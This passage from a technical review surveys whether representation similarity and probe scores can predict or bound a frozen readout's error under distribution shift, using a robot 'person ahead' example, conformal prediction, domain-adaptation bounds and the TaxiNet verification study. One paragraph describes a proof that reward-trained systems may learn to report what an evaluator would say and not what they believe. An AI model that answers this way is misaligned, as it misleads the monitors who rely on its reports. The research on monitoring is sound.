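The main test of CKA and related similarity measures is *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021). It examined whether the measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do, including its accuracy under distribution shift, and ignore changes that don't. Each measure had its own weaknesses, and in some settings every measure failed. Procrustes distance, an older measure, did surprisingly well.

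Ruiz and colleagues provide newer evidence, though they did not set out to repeat that test. They used CKA to compare the robot model's representation of a task just after learning it with its representation after it had learned all ten. On ordinary scenes, the representation drifted little and the success rate hardly changed. On altered scenes, the success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.16 to 0.48 as the model learned later ones. CKA showed more drift on those scenes, mostly in the features closest to the arm's movements and hardly any in the vision encoder.

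An engineer who computed CKA only on ordinary scenes would have had no warning of the failure. The researchers advise caution about the size of the difference, because they recorded the ordinary and altered scenes with different versions of the model. They also did not correlate CKA with success across models, so this one example can't be used to estimate how often CKA misses a failure.

### Which forecasts have evidence

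| Score | Kind of shift | Evidence as a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen readout's error under a similar shift | New colours, simulation to real robot | Predicts reward, even when the shift is new to the encoder |
| Probe accuracy on ordinary data | New to the readout only | Predicts reward for reaching |
| Probe accuracy on ordinary data | New to the encoder | Not reliable |
| Uncertainty-probe score on ordinary data | Training data from another task | Rank correlation near zero across methods |
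| Advantage of a binding probe on ordinary prompts | New names, text or amount of distraction | High rank correlation, but only six models |
| Mahalanobis similarity | Other datasets | Tracks AUC closely, but needs labels from the new data |
| Disentanglement | New to the readout only | Helps tree readouts; no separate link with reward |
| Disentanglement | Unseen combinations | No consistent link |
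| CKA and related measures | Several | Mixed |

There is even less evidence for other metrics. Garg's share of headroom stayed steady under one shift while the models' errors grew, and Kutluozen and colleagues applied their probes across two cartoon styles, but neither study compared enough models to test whether the score predicts behaviour on shifted data. No study appears to have correlated scores on unshifted data with a frozen readout's error on shifted data for concept completeness, leakage scores, interchange intervention accuracy or latent rollout consistency.

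Most existing studies also measure something weaker than the tracking claim requires. They report averages, rankings or rewards, but rarely how often a readout with a fixed threshold is wrong, and even more rarely how often it is wrong in the worst group. The robot finger study comes closest to the engineers' problem because its factors were known and it ended with a test on a real machine, but those factors described joint angles and a cube. A comparable experiment for "person ahead" would need several dozen world models, one frozen readout for each, and labelled frames from sites where people dress differently.

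## From a measured score to a guarantee under shift

Suppose the engineers have frozen a readout and measured its error on labelled frames from the training site, but have no labelled frames from the new site. They can estimate the error there from correlations across many models. A guarantee is stronger because it sets an upper limit on the error, but it always rests on an assumption about what the shift may change.

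### The density-ratio bound

Sort all frames into kinds, such as the four combinations of person and vest. Let pₖ be the share of kind k at the training site, qₖ its share at the new site, and eₖ the readout's error rate on frames of that kind. The density ratio qₖ/pₖ is how many times more often the kind occurs after the shift. If no kind has a ratio above W, then

error after = Σ qₖeₖ = Σ (qₖ/pₖ) · pₖeₖ ≤ W · Σ pₖeₖ = W · error before

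The same eₖ appears on both sides, so the labels have to mean the same thing at both sites, and the readout has to be as accurate on each kind of frame at the new site as it was at the old one. If the people without vests at the new site mostly work at night, "person, no vest" is too broad a kind. The engineers then have to split it by lighting, which may raise W.

In the vest example, the two exceptional combinations each go from 1% of frames to 25%, so W is 25. Latent B is wrong in 2% of training frames, so the bound on its error at the new site is 25 × 2% = 50%. Its actual error there is also 50%, because all its mistakes fall in the two combinations that became 25 times as common. If a shift can increase the share of just the frames that a readout gets wrong, it can always raise the error to W times its old value, or to 100% if that is lower. Tightening the bound therefore requires knowing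 more than W and the overall error.

The engineers can therefore define E, the set of environments in the tracking claim, as every environment in which no kind of frame is more than W times as common as at the training site. The claim then holds with an error share of δ if the readout's error at the training site is at most δ/W.

The bound is a poor way to compare readouts. The version of latent A that is wrong in a random 5% of frames gets a bound of 125%, which is no limit, although its error stays at 5%. The bound is this high because the overall error rate can't rule out that all of A's mistakes concern people without vests. Separate error rates for the four kinds can, and so can enough staged pairs of photographs. Once the engineers have shown that A's error rate does not depend on the vest, they can drop vests from the list of kinds. The remaining kinds, "person" and "no person", are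 equally common at both sites, so W is 1 and the bound is 5%.

### How many clean tests it takes

An error rate measured on a sample is uncertain. If the true rate is p, then n independent tests find no error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Suppose the specification allows one error in 10,000 frames at the new site. With a W of 25, the error rate at the training site can be at most one in 250,000. By the rule of three, the engineers need 750,000 independent samples from the training site without a mistake to show this with 95% confidence. If they find one mistake, they need about 1.2 million. A camera that takes ten frames a second records 750,000 in 21 hours, but near-identical neighbouring frames don't count as independent samples. If the engineers use one frame a minute instead,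 collecting 750,000 takes 17 months.

30,000 clean labelled samples from the new site would be enough. The engineers could instead test each combination of person and vest separately. About 44,000 clean samples of each, or 175,000 in total, would limit the error rate to one in 10,000 for all four combinations at once, with 95% confidence. That limit holds for any mixture of the four, so W no longer matters. The engineers would have to stage most of the frames that show people without vests, and the staged frames would have to resemble those the robot will encounter.

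If a combination never occurred in testing, its pₖ may be zero, in which case W is infinite and no sample size suffices. For example, on a site where guards turn away anyone without a vest, latent B would pass a billion tests. The test data also cannot show that W is finite, because when a combination is missing from n frames, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on pₖ, and an upper limit on W requires a lower limit on pₖ.

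A single rare group can determine how much a bound loosens under shift. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small group becomes 21 times as common while the frequency of everything else hardly changes. Any bound scaled by the largest ratio of new to old frequency is then as loose as if there were only 1/21 as much data.

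### A bound with a term that nobody can see

The engineers may not know which kinds of frame matter. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that needs no list of kinds. Let H be the set of readouts under consideration, such as all linear ones, and h any member of it. Then

error of h at the new site ≤ error of h at the old site + D + λ

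D is the largest difference between the two sites in how often a pair of readouts in H disagrees. λ is the smallest sum of errors at the two sites that a single readout in H can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the readout that reaches λ. At the new site, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most D higher than at the old site. At the old site, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

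Latents A and B disagree in 2% of frames at the training site and 50% at the new one, so if H contains only these two, D is 48%. λ is 0 because A is always right. The bound for B is 2% + 48% + 0 = 50%, which again equals its error. But the bound for A is 48%, although A never errs. D is the same for every readout in H, so after a large shift the bound barely separates good readouts from bad ones.

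D has the advantage that engineers can estimate it from unlabelled frames, for instance by training a classifier to tell the two sites apart. The estimate needs a great deal of data, though. With m unlabelled frames from each site and 95% confidence, Ben-David and colleagues add

4 · √( (2d · ln(2m) + ln 40) / m )

where d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the readouts in H are. It is 41 for linear readouts of 40 latents. With a million frames from each site, this term alone is 14 percentage points. To bring it down to one in 10,000 would take about four trillion frames.

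λ includes the error at the new site, so nobody can measure it without labels from there. Ben-David and colleagues expect it to be small in cases where adaptation is possible at all, but for a latent it need not be. Suppose the encoder kept only latent B. Vests are equally common at both sites, so B takes the values 0 and 1 as often as before, every readout of B behaves as before, and D is 0. The best readout of B is wrong in 2% of frames at one site and 50% at the other, which makes λ 52%. The whole failure is in λ, and unlabelled latents give no sign of it.

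The example also shows why the condition "labels keep their meaning" is harder to meet for latents than for images. Each frame determines whether a person is ahead, both before and after the shift. But among frames where B is 1, the share with a person ahead falls from 98% to 50%.

### Wider margins for a known shift

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to each output of a readout. The method for a readout of distance is:

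1. Freeze the readout and run it on n new labelled frames, called calibration frames.
2. Record the size of each error and sort them.
3. Choose a miss rate α, and take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin. With 99 frames and an α of 10%, this is the 90th smallest error.

If the next frame comes from the same distribution, the true distance lies within the margin with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even for a bad readout, though its margin will be wide. For a yes-or-no concept, the method returns a set of answers, and a cautious robot stops whenever "person" is in the set. The rice-pouring robot used a related calibration on recorded failures.

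Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the guarantee to a known shift. Let w(x) be the density ratio of an input x. Each calibration frame xᵢ gets the weight

w(xᵢ) / ( Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x) )

where x is the new frame. The new frame gets the remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same total, and counts as an infinite error because nobody knows its true error yet. The margin is the smallest value such that the errors up to it have a total weight of at least 1 − α.

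The guarantee requires knowing the density ratio, exactly or up to a constant factor. It also assumes that the label depends on the input in the same way before and after the shift, and that every input possible after the shift was possible before. *KMM-CP* (2026), a practical version of the method, makes the same assumptions.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wings. They fitted a linear regression, set the target coverage to 90%, and shifted the test data by drawing some measurements more often than others. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary margins contained the true value 82.2% of the time on average after the shift. Margins with the correct weights contained it 90.8% of the time, though coverage varied more between splits. The cause is a smaller effective sample size, for which they give a rule of thumb:

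effective n = ( Σ w(xᵢ) )² / Σ w(xᵢ)²

In the vest example, w is 0.51 for the common combinations and 25 for the rare ones, so 1,000 calibration frames have an effective sample size of about 78. A new frame of a person without a vest has a normalized weight of 25/1,025, or 2.4%. If α is 1%, this weight exceeds α, so the margin for that frame is infinite and the robot has to stop regardless of its readout. A finite margin requires about 2,500 calibration frames at this α, and about 250,000 if α is 0.01%.

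The choice of input matters as much as the amount of data. If the engineers compute w from latent B alone, every weight is the same, because B has the same distribution at both sites. The "corrected" answers are wrong as often as the uncorrected ones. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also covers label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same. Weights for label shift would not help either, because people are equally common at both sites and only their clothing differs.

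Even a correct guarantee holds only on average, over all frames and all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. The misses may all involve people without vests, and an unlucky calibration set may give margins that are too narrow. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* addresses the second problem by targeting higher coverage than required, so that the guarantee holds with high confidence for the calibration set actually used.

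### Errors close to the training data

A density ratio can't cover a situation that never occurred in the data. A smoothness assumption can, if the new situation is close to an old one. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, consider a vehicle that reads its position from a camera. They assume that the readout's error changes by at most S for each unit of distance from a training state, up to a radius r. Then

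error at a state ≤ error at a training state + S · distance between them

If a readout is off by at most 10 centimetres at the training positions and S is 0.2, its error half a metre away is at most 20 centimetres.

The engineers still have to keep the vehicle near its training data, and perception errors push it off course. Dean and colleagues break this circle by combining two inequalities. Let e be the largest perception error during a run, d the largest distance from the training states, R the largest error at those states, d₀ the distance that the vehicle would reach with perfect perception, and Φ the distance that an error of one unit can push it off course:

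e ≤ R + S · d and d ≤ d₀ + Φ · e

Substituting one into the other gives

e ≤ (R + S · d₀) / (1 − S · Φ)

provided that S · Φ is below 1 and d never exceeds r. (The paper prints this formula without the S in front of d₀.) Suppose that R is 10 centimetres, S is 0.2, d₀ is 50 centimetres, Φ is 1.5 and r is 1 metre. The perception error then never exceeds 29 centimetres, and the vehicle stays within 93 centimetres of its training states. Designers can't change S without a new readout, but they can choose a controller with a smaller Φ. For some systems, the researchers prove, no weaker condition on Φ would keep the vehicle stable.

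They tested the idea on images of a moving white circle and in a driving simulator, with three kinds of readout. The errors grew with distance from the training data roughly as they had assumed. Controllers designed with the condition on Φ stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away until perception failed.

The proof assumes that the vehicle's dynamics are linear and that both the dynamics and S are known. Estimating S requires dense sampling around each training state, and the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At ten points per variable, two variables need 100 samples and six need a million.

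The proof also assumes that each state always produces the same image, although it can allow for noise that changes the readout by a limited amount. Clothing isn't noise of this kind for latent B, because removing a vest changes B's output from right to wrong even when nobody moves. Engineers could add clothing to the state, but they would then have to choose a distance in centimetres to represent the difference between wearing a vest and not wearing one.

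### A proof built on measured errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, put a measured error rate into a safety proof. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The specification requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the line and to keep its heading within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

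Nobody can write down what a camera will see on a taxiway, so the researchers replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it gave each answer for each true state. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
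| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

An aircraft heading straight therefore appears to head left with a probability of 2,139/7,035, or 30%. The researchers combined such probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement. A program called a model checker then computed the probability that the aircraft breaks a rule within a given number of steps. This took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, because the size of the calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network.

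They also added a guard that rejects an image if TaxiNet's internal activations match a pattern associated with large errors. The guard accepted 82% of the images. Heading accuracy on these was 76%, compared with 70% overall, and the computed risk of breaking a rule fell. Activations can therefore contribute to a guarantee even if nobody has matched them to a human concept.

The result holds only if the test images are independent samples from a fixed distribution and the images in operation come from that same distribution. Păsăreanu and colleagues state both conditions and leave relaxing them to future work. They computed confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but the calculations became too slow beyond four steps. The intervals don't account for any confusion that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never output "right" for "left" in 2,101 images,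 but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as one in 700.

The calculation also treats the perception error at each step as independent, but real errors often persist. At the training site, latent B misses the same 2% of people in every frame because they aren't wearing vests, so the chance of it missing a person in 15 frames in a row is 2%. If the errors were independent, that chance would be 0.02¹⁵, or about 3 in 10²⁶.

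Later work also tries to check the conditions. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats the environment as an unknown probability distribution, builds its model of perception from sample runs, and adds a test of whether the guarantee is valid where the system will operate. Like λ, this test needs data from the new environment.

### Does robust behaviour require a causal model?

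All these bounds start from a readout and establish how far its accuracy extends. Richens and Everitt (2024) start from behaviour instead. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they prove that an agent that does well under enough different shifts must have learned which variables in its environment influence which others, and how strongly. If so, robust behaviour would itself be evidence that the concepts are somewhere in the system.

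The theorem measures performance by regret, which is how much worse an agent does on average than the best possible policy. The shifts are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing or reversing its value. If the agent's regret is at most δ under all these shifts, anyone who can observe its choices can reconstruct an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

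A simple case gives the idea of the proof. A robot at a blind corner gains 1 point if it drives on and nobody is there, loses 9 points if somebody is, and gets 0 if it stops. Its best policy is to stop when the probability of a person exceeds 10%. Suppose an experimenter places a person behind the corner in a share q of trials, tells the robot what q is, and raises it until the robot starts to stop. If this happens at a q of 6.25%, the robot must put the ordinary probability of a person at 4%, because

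0.0625 + 0.9375 · 0.04 = 0.10

The experimenter can use many such mixtures to work out how all the variables that affect the outcome depend on one another, except in rare, finely balanced cases.

The premise is very demanding, because the agent has to do well under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, and the experimenter has to know the agent's goal. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, so it applies to a classifier but not to a moving robot. Richens and Everitt expect that this last restriction can be removed, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites a later extension to decisions that do affect the environment.

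To use the theorem, engineers would measure regret under each intervention. A robot that relies on vests would fail when they removed the vests. A robot that passed every test would already have shown the behaviour the specification requires. The theorem would also imply that its policy contains the same information as a causal model, but not that any latent represents "person ahead" or that a simple readout could find it.

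Richens and Everitt tested their reconstruction on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with two yes-or-no variables. The reconstructed models became less accurate as the allowed regret increased. A sequel, *General agents contain world models* (2025), recovers an environment's dynamics from the policy of an agent that can pursue many goals, but leaves application to existing agents for future work. No one appears to have measured a trained network's regret across the required range of interventions.

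Friedl and colleagues prove a result that limits how useful such a model is to a monitor. They study question-answering systems trained with rewards from an evaluator. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would make mistakes in some other situation. If the training method doesn't favor any one of the systems that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that gives the answer the evaluator would give rather than the answer the system has most reason to believe. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally under all shifts learns to reproduce them.

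For the robot, "an annotator would label this frame 'person'" is a spurious correlate of "a person is ahead". The two match in every correctly labelled frame but differ when a worker is behind a pallet and annotators would overlook them. The theorem applies to training methods that evaluate a system only by its behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that also examine latents.

### Concepts that any good model must contain

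Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one model's latent is guaranteed to be a function of another's, even if the two work quite differently inside. Their answer could apply to a person's concept and a network's latent. They consider two observations, X₁ and X₂, about which both models make the same predictions. Two conditions matter:

- Mediation: once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The latent accounts for everything the two have in common.
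- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to determine the latent.

A latent that meets both conditions is called natural. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either half of the container, and apart from the temperature, the molecules in one half give almost no information about those in the other.

The main theorem connects a redundant latent with a mediating one. Whatever can be read from either observation alone is something they share, and a mediating latent contains everything they share. It must therefore determine the redundant latent. The result also holds approximately, with errors in bits:

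H(redundant latent | mediating latent) ≤ ε_med + 2 · ε_red

Here ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once the mediating latent is known, and ε_red is the uncertainty about the redundant latent that remains after seeing only X₁ or only X₂, whichever leaves more. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent in one model is guaranteed to be a function of every mediating latent another model might use.

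Let X₁ and X₂ be views from two cameras on the robot. "Person ahead" is redundant if each camera shows the person. The concept isn't natural, because the views also share the vest, the lighting and the background. But the theorem requires mediation only from the model's latents. If those latents account for everything the views share, they must determine whether a person is ahead.

Latent B slightly violates mediation at the training site. Suppose each view shows only whether there is a person and whether there is a vest. Given B, the views still share 0.14 bits of information about whether a person is present. The theorem therefore allows up to 0.14 bits of uncertainty about "person", which is exactly how much B leaves. At the new site, the shared information and the uncertainty are both 1 bit. The conditions thus apply to one distribution at a time, and a small error before a shift can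 be a large one afterwards.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post on the same theory, describes a related weakness. Two models may have very different natural latents even when their predictions nearly agree by a standard measure. Another post, *a robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, gives a more encouraging result. If a latent stays approximately natural as the proportions of a mixture of distributions change, it is also approximately natural in each component. Engineers could therefore test the conditions on different mixtures of day and night frames, or of data from several sites.

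To apply the theorem, researchers would need to measure both errors, ε_red and ε_med. A probe on a single view gives an upper limit on ε_red, because the average number of bits it needs per label is at least the remaining uncertainty. ε_med is much harder to measure, because that requires showing that two images have nothing in common beyond what the latents record. The worked example in *Natural Latents* is a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Its ε_red is 0.058 bits, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch. No study appears to have measured the two conditions in a trained network. Even if one did, the theorem would guarantee only that some function from the latents to the concept exists, and that function could be too complicated to find or could change from site to site.

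### Which scores a bound can use

The bounds on a readout need an error rate, or the size of its errors in real units. Some common scores convert into one. Balanced accuracy limits misses and false alarms, since neither rate can exceed twice the shortfall from 1. The average number of bits per label limits the error rate of a yes-or-no probe, because each wrong answer costs at least one bit. For a numerical concept, R² and the concept's variance give the mean squared error, and

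P( |error| > τ ) ≤ (mean squared error) / τ²

This conversion is very loose. It can guarantee that errors exceed 30 centimetres in at most one frame in 1,000 only if the typical error is below 1 centimetre. If distances have a standard deviation of 4 metres, this requires an R² above 0.99999. Counting the large errors directly is much better.

| Score | What a bound can take from it |
|---|---|
| Frozen readout's error rate for each kind of frame | The error before the shift, and the exact error after a known change in proportions |
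| Size of a frozen readout's errors | Conformal margins and smoothness bounds |
| The same errors on predicted latents, step by step | Limits for rules that a controller checks in advance |
| Balanced accuracy, bits per label, R² | An upper limit on the error rate, often a loose one |
| Staged pairs, interventional robustness score | Which properties do not affect the error, so that W can be smaller |
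| Interchange intervention accuracy | An error rate for the model's behaviour after a swap, not for a readout |
| Correlation, AUC | Nothing until someone fixes a threshold and counts errors |
| RSA, CKA | Nothing, because they involve no fixed readout |
| Mutual information gap, DCI disentanglement and completeness | Nothing, because they measure how information is divided among latents |
| Latent rollout consistency | Nothing about a single concept, because it pools all latents |

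The conversions for bits per label and R² are valid only for a frozen probe. Online code length, for instance, averages over many retrained probes, so it doesn't limit the error of any one of them.

No calculation can turn a similarity or disentanglement score into an error rate. These scores stay the same when a latent changes sign, but flipping the sign of latent B would raise the error of its frozen readout at the training site from 2% to 98%.
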